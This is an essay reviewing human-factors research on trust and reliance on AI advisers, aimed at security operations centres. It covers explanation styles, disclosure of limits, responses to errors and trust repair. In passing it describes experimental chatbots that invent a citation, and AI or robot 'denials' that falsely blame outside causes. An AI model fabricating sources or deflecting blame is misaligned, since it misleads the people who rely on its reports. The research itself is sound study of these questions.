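*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of explanation styles for security alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the verdict, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats.

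| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 |

The counterfactual result fits the effort argument, since an analyst can look up an address on a list. Participants decided fastest with the written reasoning, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically, so it is odd that Rajhans recommends it as the main style for junior analysts.

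The results do not show which style improves people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, because Rajhans gives no separate figures for the two and does not report how often the AI was right. If the AI was usually right, the most persuasive style would also have produced the most correct decisions. The study had no group without explanations, and each percentage comes from only 96 decisions. Evidence from other fields is also inconclusive. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that some studies credit counterfactuals with increasing trust and careful thought, while others found only extra mental work.

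The effort argument also helps explain why wrong "harmless" verdicts misled so many analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial. To verify that an email contains nothing suspicious, an analyst must repeat the whole investigation. A better explanation for a cleared email would list what the agent examined and what it could not open, so the analyst could check what it missed.

Links to sources can also make checking easy. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they offer weak support, presumably because many readers see the link but don't open it.

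An assistant can also vary its explanations with the user's trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low and reasons for a different answer when trust was high. Under-reliance among low-trust users fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance among high-trust users fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. This method requires measuring the user's trust at that moment, which is hard to do in a busy SOC.

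### Telling people beforehand where the AI fails

Advance disclosure should help people focus their checking on the AI's weak spots, but they can't learn where those are from a general statement. In the income experiment, telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time raised their odds of following its right and wrong answers by about the same amount, although the increase for wrong answers could be due to chance. This is to be expected, since the number is the same in every case. Behzad and colleagues recount that research since 2019 has shown that people trust an AI more when they see a high accuracy figure.

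The general disclaimer in the LSAT experiment may have worked because people saw it only a few times. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a permanent warning.

Ventura and colleagues tested the effects of disclosing an AI's limitations. They had 418 people in the UK rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Before starting, one group saw no examples of the AI's predictions, while three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a lot. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no detectable difference. Disclosing the limitation changed people's ratings of individual predictions, but had no reliable effect on their trust in the system overall.

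The study measured trust, so it has no figures for how often people followed right or wrong advice. The limitation it disclosed was also hard to use, because someone who knows only that a small blur can mislead the AI can't tell which of the 15 predictions were affected.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction they received beforehand. Part of that result comes from how they measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance on that person's cases. That distance would vary with the cases even if everyone gave the same trust rating. The two were much closer in the raw trust ratings, where the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%. People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but nobody told them which predictions were right.

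Disclosure works better when people can apply it to the case in front of them. In the income experiment, "accuracy for similar people" came from a second model trained to predict when the first would fail. The second model was right only 66% of the time, but its figures helped people about as much as confidence scores did. Like confidence scores, they misled people when they were too high. A SOC could use its audit results similarly, for example by marking cleared emails from newly registered domains if the filter often misses threats among them.

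Documentation that people read once seems to be a less dependable way to improve reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche found contradictory results for model cards, which describe an AI's training data, intended uses and known biases. Some studies reported less automation bias, while others reported no effect.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses for a second look serve this purpose. People using an AI may have to commit to their own answer first, wait before seeing the AI's answer, or write down why the AI's answer might be wrong. Those who answer first can compare their answer with the AI's and look harder where the two disagree.

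In the best-known experiment, from 2021, forcing reduced people's reliance on the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which makes such designs difficult to keep in daily use. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

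Making people answer before they see advice gives them a chance to use their own judgement, so it helps most when that judgement is good. In the LSAT experiment, everyone answered first, yet the group given plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answers. They had some reason to, since people's first answers were right only 36% of the time and the advice was right half the time. The West Point cadets also answered first and seldom followed wrong advice, but they were better at their task.

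It may also make people stubborn. In the puzzle experiment with 27 people, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This helps confident people keep correct answers but also makes them less likely to fix wrong ones.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Their estimates became more accurate on average, but the results were worse around 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells that some genetic tests need. Experts moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side 38 times when the AI's advice was wrong, and from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times when it was right.

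Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 assisted judgements and report an automation bias rate of 7%. The share of wrong advice that experts followed would be higher, because the 560 include many judgements where the AI was right. However, some experts would probably have changed their minds after two weeks even without AI, and we can't tell how many because no group repeated the task unaided.

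The experiment also measured anchoring, the pull of a number on a person's own estimate. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of about 0.55 to their earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, so an expert who had estimated 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would end up near 29%, on the other side of the threshold. The pull was weaker but still present when the AI's estimate was poor, which suggests that the experts could tell good estimates from poor ones to some extent. With a ten-second limit, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Wrong changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

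An expert who recorded an estimate immediately before seeing the AI's might resist this pull better, but the experiment did not test that. Doing this for every case would also remove much of the benefit of an AI in a SOC, which is that analysts don't have to judge every case fully themselves. In the earlier phishing example, hiding the verdict added about nine hours to a week's checking. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is therefore most practical for a random sample of cases and for the few decisions where a mistake would be disastrous, such as approving a strike.

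The table compares the measures. The effects come from different tasks and groups of people, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Intervention | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Falls for unconfident errors, rises for confident ones (Behzad and colleagues) | Falls | Small |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | Falls (Bo and colleagues) | Probably rises | Moderate |
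| Explanation that is quick to check | Falls (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Fell on the LSAT (Cohen and colleagues) | Small; can save time on hard tasks |
| Explanation that is hard to check | Unchanged, or may rise | Unchanged, or may fall | Reading time, with little benefit |
| General accuracy figure | May rise | Falls slightly | Almost none |
| General warning | Fell on the LSAT, but may wear off | No clear change | Almost none |
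| Disclosure specific to the case | Falls where the figure is low, rises where it is wrongly high | Falls | Small for the user; developers need data on past errors |
| Deciding first | Often falls, but not in every study | Often rises | A full extra judgement per case |

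## How errors damage trust

Displays and procedures can help people catch more of an AI's errors, but they will still miss some. When people discover that an AI was wrong, the damage to their trust depends on how confident the AI was, how serious the mistake was and when it happened. Whether they keep using the AI also depends on how well they think they could do the task themselves.

### Betting on an AI's answers

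Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured trust with small bets. They showed 297 people 60 questions each, with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the AI was correct. They won the amount they bet if their judgement was right and lost it if it was wrong. The researchers had ChatGPT invent the questions, such as which painting was discovered in a hidden vault in 2020. Nobody could know or look up the answers, so the AI's confidence was the only clue.

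The AI's confidence was normally a good clue to whether its answer was right. The AI was right about 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only answers like these. A second group saw ten of them, then five wrong answers given with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. A third group saw the same sequence, except that the five unusual answers were right but had only 10–40% confidence.

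Bets averaged about 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw confident errors. The control group judged 89% of answers correctly, compared with 78% for the second group, although the 78% probably includes the five misleading questions. From then on, the control group won 5.2 cents per question and the second group won 4.0.

The third group's bets fell less, but its winnings were almost as low, at 4.2 cents per question. An AI that is needlessly unsure may therefore cost its users nearly as much money as one that is confidently wrong.

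The researchers also varied the number of confident errors, with 27 to 39 people in each group:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
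| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident error by the AI had no clear effect on people's bets, but three or more lowered them significantly. After five or more errors, people's judgements became more accurate again towards the end, but their bets barely recovered. Most of the lost winnings came from smaller bets when there were five errors, and from less accurate judgements when there were nine.

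The bets are an odd measure of trust, because people were betting on their own judgement, not the AI. Someone who was certain that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents on that. A lower bet therefore means that people felt less able to tell when the AI was right, which is close to distrusting its confidence scores. Betting less also cost them money. Since a bet could win or lose the same amount, anyone who cared only about average winnings should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong.

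The experiment doesn't prove that confidence caused the damage, because the group that saw five confident errors also saw five errors in a row, and no group saw five unconfident errors in a row. Confidence probably did matter, since Li and Steyvers's learning model also predicts that a confident error damages trust more than an unconfident one.

In another version, 62 people answered a mixture of trivia and maths questions, and the AI made confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, where the AI had behaved normally. People evidently kept somewhat separate expectations for the two subjects, but errors in one also reduced their trust in the other.

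The researchers also found that a person's earlier bets predicted each new bet better than the AI's confidence in the current answer did. This may partly reflect temperament, since cautious people bet less throughout. Sessions averaged less than seven minutes, so the study can't show whether people would still have been wary the next day.

### Severe errors and late errors

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the severity and timing of an AI's errors. The 364 participants imagined being either military operators checking for threats or social media moderators protecting teenagers. Each saw an AI classify 14 images and learned after each one whether the AI was right. The AI made at most one mistake, always a false alarm. The mistake came on the first image, on the last or at a random point,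 and was either severe or minor, according to ratings from an earlier group of 117 people.

Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after the last image. These are the averages across both settings:

| | No error | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Minor | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |

A severe error lowered trust, most of all when it came at the end, while a minor error made no visible difference whenever it came. Severity (p = 0.039), timing (p < 0.001) and their interaction (p = 0.005) all had significant effects. Without the groups that saw no error, severity and timing remained barely significant, but the interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

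When the researchers compared individual groups, they found significant differences only in the military setting, where trust was 0.74 to 0.91 points lower after a severe error at the end than after a minor error or no error. They did not report a significant difference between a severe error at the end and the same error at the beginning, so the evidence that timing matters is weaker than it appears from the averages.

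Freel and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving in military settings. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." But the effects of error severity and timing didn't differ significantly between the military and social media settings (p = 0.58), and neither did average trust (p = 0.12). In the social media setting, a severe late error also lowered trust by 0.55 points compared with no error. That drop was not significant (p = 0.34), but it could easily be real, since the study had 16 groups of only about 23 people and used a strict correction for the many comparisons.

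Earlier findings on timing also conflict. Freel and colleagues describe one study in which people lost more trust in a robot when it failed at the end of a task, and another in which severe errors did more harm at the beginning. They also mention a suggestion that any noticeable error lowers trust by about the same amount, but their own results contradict it.

The research did not test missed threats, which usually matter more in a SOC, and people may react differently to them. Participants also only imagined the consequences, and they rated their trust without having to decide whether to use the AI again.

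### Algorithm aversion

In the best-known experiments on this subject, people did have to make that decision, with their own money at stake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 people in total. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory and a statistical model predicted how well business students had done, using the same information from the students' applications.

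The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, one saw the model's results, one did both, and one skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile earned a dollar.

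People who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who hadn't, even though it made better predictions. This happened in all four studies that compared such groups. In two of them, people predicted how many airline passengers departed from each US state, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the studies, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model outperform the human, and most still bet on the human. In the first study, choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions.

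Seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in it every time, but seeing their own errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive an error more easily when a human makes it than when an algorithm does.

That comparison is partly unfair, because people know much more about their own judgement than about an unfamiliar model. After years of experience, 15 more predictions shouldn't change your opinion of yourself much. The fourth study is a better test, since participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.30 among people who had seen no results and 2.86 among those who had seen the model's. Confidence in the stranger was 3.11 and 2.79 in the equivalent groups. Confidence in the model still fell more, despite its smaller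 errors, but the difference was modest. People also chose the model over a stranger more often than they chose it over themselves, although these were separate studies.

Participants believed that people are better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they are right, a model's error deserves more concern than a person's, because a model that never changes will repeat the mistake whenever it gets the same input.

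The choice was also all or nothing. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Some of the original aversion may therefore have been reluctance to give up all control.

### When the task seems easy

The second study shows why it matters how easy a task seems. All 206 participants saw both the model's results and their own. The researchers paid some of them for predictions within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than the usual five. These participants were less likely to choose the model. They were about as confident in it as the others were, but more confident in themselves (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67).

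People can stop relying on an AI without trusting it any less, because they think they can manage alone. After a phishing filter makes a mistake, an analyst who finds phishing easy to spot has more reason to stop using the filter than one who finds it hard.

An error on an easy case may also damage trust itself more, because it suggests that the AI lacks a basic ability. One participant in Freel and colleagues' experiment complained that the AI had made a potentially deadly mistake that a human would not have made. But neither experiment compared errors on easy cases with errors on hard ones.

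### Are machines judged more harshly than people?

Some later evidence supports the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people, who judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human ones. Describing algorithms as the usual way to make the decision could offset this bias. The Week's *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving* (2025) argues more broadly that people fixate on the flaws of new technology and grow more tolerant as it becomes familiar. If that is right, results from 2015 may overstate how harshly people judge AI now.

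In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI adviser also lost much more of its influence after a record of mistakes than the human advisers did.

Other studies found the opposite. In a master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) had people build block structures guided by either a robot or a person, who gave wrong instructions in the second round. People trusted the robot less at first, but trust in the person fell more sharply after the mistake. The study was small, and Guo recruited participants partly through friends. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) reports an experiment with 250 people in which human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether minor or severe.

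The results of Qin and colleagues don't contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because the studies measured different reactions, anger and refusal to rely on someone or something. You might be furious with a careless colleague and still ask for their help tomorrow, or feel nothing towards a faulty program and delete it.

The tasks differed too. Forecasting produces a number that anyone can compare with the truth, and people may expect a machine to be good at it. Building with blocks is a shared physical activity, and participants also judged whether their partner meant well. In the grading experiment by Goulas and colleagues, teachers corrected an overly harsh score less when they thought an AI had given it. This was leniency towards a machine, but the teachers never learned that the score was wrong and may not have noticed the error.

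Prior expectations may explain most of the disagreement. In the forecasting studies, people who had seen no results had more confidence in the model than in the human. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed the AI's advice more than human advice from the start. In Guo's, they initially trusted the person more. In all three, whichever adviser or partner people had first favoured lost more trust after making mistakes. Higher expectations would produce this pattern by making mistakes more disappointing, even if people had no special prejudice against machines. But nobody designed these studies to be compared this way, and an experiment that varied people's expectations directly would be a much better test.

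An AI doesn't necessarily gain trust when a person makes a mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course timetable with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked a problem and an AI helped correct it. Every timetable ended up correct, but people still trusted the adviser less after the mistake, and they didn't trust the AI any more for its help. An AI that quietly prevents a SOC's mistakes may likewise earn little trust to offset what it loses when it visibly fails.

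### Justified and excessive losses of trust

Trust in an AI should fall when an error shows that the AI is less reliable than people had thought. Trust falls too far if people then underestimate the AI, or if they abandon it for something worse.

In the largest forecasting study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, and how many they would rank exactly right themselves. Some participants had seen no results, and others had seen both the model's results and their own.

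| | Estimate without seeing results | Estimate after seeing results | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participants themselves | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

People who had seen the model's results expected about half as much of it as people who hadn't, and they were still far too optimistic, so their lower opinion of it was justified. But they were wrong to reject the model when the alternative was worse. Even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

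If an AI's accuracy never changes, it doesn't matter whether its one mistake in 14 answers came first or last. Someone with no prior opinion could estimate its accuracy with Laplace's rule of succession, (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2), which gives 94% after 14 right answers and 88% after 13 right and one wrong, in any order. Any extra loss of trust for a late error in that experiment was therefore excessive. But in security, a recent error can deserve more weight, because it may mean that attackers have found a way past the AI.

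A severe error can justify a larger loss of trust than a minor one, even though it is no better evidence of how often the AI is wrong. People who discover that the AI's mistakes can do much more harm than they thought have good reason to rely on it less.

The slow recovery in the betting game was also more reasonable than it looks. In normal operation, the AI gave a right answer with at least 70% confidence on about a quarter of the questions. Just after the five confident errors, a typical participant had seen about three right answers at that level of confidence and five wrong ones. By the end of the session, they had seen about 14 right and five wrong. Someone who weighted every answer equally would still have thought that such answers were right only 74% of the time. All of them had been right since the five errors, but participants could not know that the errors had ended.

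The loss of trust can also spread too widely. In the game with two subjects, people became warier about questions on which the AI was as reliable as ever. A SOC can make the same mistake. Suppose a filter catches 90 of every 100 threats, while analysts working alone catch 83, as analysts did in Microsoft's trial. A team that switches the filter off after a bad miss will let through seven more threats per 100. If most of the filter's misses involve one new kind of attachment, the team would do better to send those attachments to analysts and keep using the filter for everything else.

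## What repairs trust after a failure, and why recovery is slow

A team that switches off its phishing filter after a bad miss will later have to decide whether to switch it back on. The filter's maker can attempt what researchers call trust repair, either with words, such as an apology or an explanation, or by showing that the filter now works. Most experiments have tested words, which on average have helped only a little. Better performance is a stronger reason to trust the filter, but it can take hundreds or thousands of cases to demonstrate.

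### How each kind of message is supposed to work

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes four common messages and how each is meant to restore trust. In the examples here, a filter has missed a malicious invoice.

| Message | Example | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I missed that email." | People forgive the error |
| Explanation | "The attachment had a password, so I couldn't scan it." | People understand the error |
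| Promise | "I will do better with invoices." | People forget the error and think about the future |
| Denial | "The mail server was at fault." | People blame something else |

Esterwood links denials to misinformation because they usually rely on inaccurate claims. A true denial is an explanation. If the mail server did deliver the invoice before the filter could scan it, the team needs to know that.

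Messages meant to repair trust can change people's beliefs about a system's ability (whether it is competent), its integrity (whether it is honest and follows acceptable principles) or its benevolence (whether it acts for their good). For a phishing filter, ability matters most, and an apology contains no information about the filter's ability.

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, treat trust repair as a form of persuasion. They predict that if people have the time and motivation to think an informative explanation through, its effect will last and will grow with repetition. A bare apology takes no effort to absorb, but its effect should fade over time and weaken with repetition. If they are right, explanations will work poorly in a busy SOC, because an analyst with three hundred alerts waiting may read only the apology. They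 fitted the theory to earlier results, so it still needs direct tests.

The effect of an explanation also depends on why the failure happened. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored people's belief in a partner's ability, integrity and benevolence, while explaining a deliberate choice restored only their belief in the partner's ability. Suppose the filter let the invoice through because managers had raised the alarm threshold to save analysts' time. An explanation might convince the analysts that the filter works as designed, but not that the managers were right to raise the threshold.

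### Robots that apologise

Much of the evidence comes from studies of robots. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Each study compared at least one repair strategy with no repair. The strategies had a small but statistically significant effect overall, and apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

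An earlier experiment by the same two researchers tested repeated errors. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then gave an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. In a simulated warehouse, the robot fetched boxes and the person checked their serial numbers. The team lost time when the robot brought a wrong box, and could also lose points.

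After three mistakes, none of the four types of message had fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. Denials worked worst, and the other three worked about equally well.

That goes further than the evidence. The task involved only ten boxes, so a robot that fetches the wrong one three times is unreliable, and people were right not to fully restore their opinion of it. The researchers also measured trustworthiness only once, so the experiment can't show whether a message worked after the first mistake and then stopped working. Esterwood reports that in a related experiment, which measured trust after each of three mistakes, the messages made a significant difference only after the second.

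A smaller study followed trust for longer after a single incident. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire for 30 seconds because it was helping somebody leave the building, which the player couldn't see. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot had to help with an evacuation first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game:

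| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost to its earlier level. Without an explanation, players regained about half of the trust they had lost. This suggests that researchers who measure trust immediately after a message may miss most of its effect.

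However, each group had only 19 people, and the explanation made little difference on a longer questionnaire. Players answered it before and after the game, and their scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it. The robot had also done nothing wrong, so its explanation was better than any a filter could give after missing a threat.

Actions may repair trust better than words. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite a study in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. In another study they cite, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than if it had not responded to its first failure. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective response to a robot's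 repeated violations.

In an experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that froze, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the failure, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong and left the person to fix it. This kind of repair requires the machine to detect its own error. A filter that classifies a threat as safe with high confidence can't acknowledge the mistake until someone discovers it.

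### Messages from AI advisers

An adviser on a screen has no body or face, and people often can't check its answers. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied trust repair under these conditions with 300 people. Half judged an AI's identifications of animals, and half judged its identifications of shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as a cat or a circle, and others were unfamiliar, such as a markhor (a wild goat) or a shape the researchers had invented. People could therefore catch the AI's mistakes on familiar pictures but had to guess on the rest.

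The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten pictures, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, one group saw an apology, one a promise, one a denial and one an announcement that the AI's model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message. The researchers followed the update announcement with a six-second pause to make it believable, but the AI was simulated and there was no update. Its accuracy recovered in the same way for everyone.

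Average trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale for shapes after the bad stretch, and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. The comparisons that Pareek and colleagues report imply these differences in final trust, relative to people who saw no message:

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

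Only the model update did significantly better than silence. Pareek and colleagues also describe the apology as effective, but it significantly outperformed only the denial, which is weak evidence that apologising works. With 30 people per group in each task, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from apologising.

The participants' comments help explain the results. Some thought a machine couldn't be sorry because it has no feelings. One distrusted the AI more after its promise because "I assumed it was doing its best already." People who saw the denial had just watched the AI misidentify everyday animals or shapes, so they thought the denial was an attempt to deceive them. An update gave participants a cause for the errors and a reason to think that cause had been fixed.

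*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of chatbot apology: a rote one that was little more than "I'm sorry", an empathic one that focused on the user's feelings, and an explanatory one that described how the mistake happened. The 162 participants watched a fictional user catch a chatbot in an error and chose the apology they preferred.

Participants generally preferred apologies with explanations. They preferred empathy when the chatbot had given a woman stereotyped career advice, and they had no clear preference when it had invented a citation. A correct answer followed every apology, so the study shows which wording people like but not whether they would believe the chatbot's next citation.

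OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises two experiments in which an AI or a human expert helped people estimate weights or score attractiveness. The adviser gave several accurate estimates, then made a large error. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore people's confidence in its advice or their use of it.

For weights, blaming something external ("the information fed into the AI did not include similar images") worked better than blaming the AI's own limitations. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* explored the same question with 193 people in a stock market game. According to Pareek and colleagues, machine-like advisers in that study regained more trust when they blamed outside causes, and human-like ones when they blamed themselves.

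An AI's training data is only partly an external cause of its failures, because somebody chose the data. Saying that the AI "had never seen such an image" may describe the same fault as saying that it "cannot handle such images". The first explanation repairs trust better, but it also directs attention away from the developer.

### When trust and reliance recover separately

People can say they trust an AI again and still not use it, or go back to using it without feeling any better about it. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which 261 people used a conversational AI that failed and then tried to regain their trust. Human-like messages and technical explanations restored stated trust about equally well, but significantly more people kept using the AI after a technical explanation, a difference that a survey of trust alone would have missed.

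The experiments that OwnYourAI summarises also found that, after an error and an apology, people's reliance on advice fell more when the adviser was an AI than when it was a human. They measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice, so someone who guessed a weight of 60 kilograms, heard 80 and settled on 70 scored 0.5. This score fell by 0.45 for an AI adviser and by 0.34 for a human one. People's stated confidence did not show the same difference. Explaining the cause of the error helped restore reliance on the weight estimates but had no significant effect on confidence.

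In a workplace, trust and use can differ for simpler reasons. If a manager requires analysts to use a filter, usage will recover the next morning whatever they think of it. If the analysts quietly recheck everything the filter clears, a survey might find low trust while the software's logs show constant use. To see what analysts really do, the organisation would have to count how often they overrule the AI or repeat its work.

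Relying more on an AI, or continuing to use it, is good only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it, and the people in these experiments had little evidence about whether it was.

### Why a careful person should recover slowly

Suppose an AI has just been fixed and gets its next n cases right. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run that long is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

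(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule that an audit with no errors relies on, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate. Solving for n shows how many cases it takes to rule out a given rate:

| To show that the error rate is below | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error | Days at ten checked cases a day, no errors |
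|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 3 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 300 |

Ten right answers are weak evidence that an AI is reliable, since they are compatible with an error rate of about 26%. If anything, participants who heard about the model update regained trust too quickly, because after only ten more answers, which were no more accurate than the first ten, they trusted the AI more than they had at the beginning.

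A reliable system can also fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half of the 1% limit, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. A team that demands a perfect run will often reject a system that is good enough, so it makes sense to decide beforehand how many cases to check and how many errors to allow.

The cases also have to be independent and similar to future ones. Three hundred copies of the same phishing email are closer to one case than to 300. If the filter failed on an unusual kind of attachment, a long run of successes on ordinary mail is little evidence that the fault is gone. If a company gets 3,000 alerts a day and one in 500 involves that kind of attachment, it will see six a day and need 50 days to collect 300.

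One error can undo much of the progress in rebuilding trust because it is stronger evidence than a right answer. Suppose an analyst thinks that a repair either worked, leaving the AI with an error rate of 1%, or failed, leaving a rate of 10%. A right answer is 99% likely if the repair worked and 90% likely if it failed, so it raises the odds that the repair worked by a factor of only 1.1. An error is ten times as likely if the repair failed, so it takes about 24 right answers to make up for one error. People who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly may be weighing the evidence correctly.

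All of this assumes that someone sees the AI's decisions. A person who has stopped using the AI sees no new cases, so their upper bound on its error rate stays the same however much the AI improves. Esterwood makes a similar point about robots, which may improve after a mistake without people ever getting the chance to see it. People who do use the AI also need to find out whether it was right, or they won't learn much more than those who stopped using it.

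Most repair experiments are designed so that participants keep seeing the system's work after it fails. In Webb and colleagues' study, players couldn't put out some fires without the robot, and in Pareek and colleagues' study, participants had to look at all thirty of the AI's answers. An analyst who can ignore a filter may never see it perform well, which is what restored trust in these studies.

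### Repair through performance

After an AI fails, an organisation can find out why, test it on that kind of case, run it for a while with no power to act, and then restore its authority one task at a time, rather than leaving it switched off or giving back all its former powers at once.

Diagnosing a failure limits how much the team has to prove again. If the filter missed the invoice because it can't scan password-protected attachments, its record on other attachments still counts. Tabatabaei and colleagues found that people's ratings of a robot fell less when it repeated the same fault than when it failed in different ways, which makes sense because people can plan around a familiar fault. They also describe a study of logistics professionals whose trust in an imperfect AI planning system grew as they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions.

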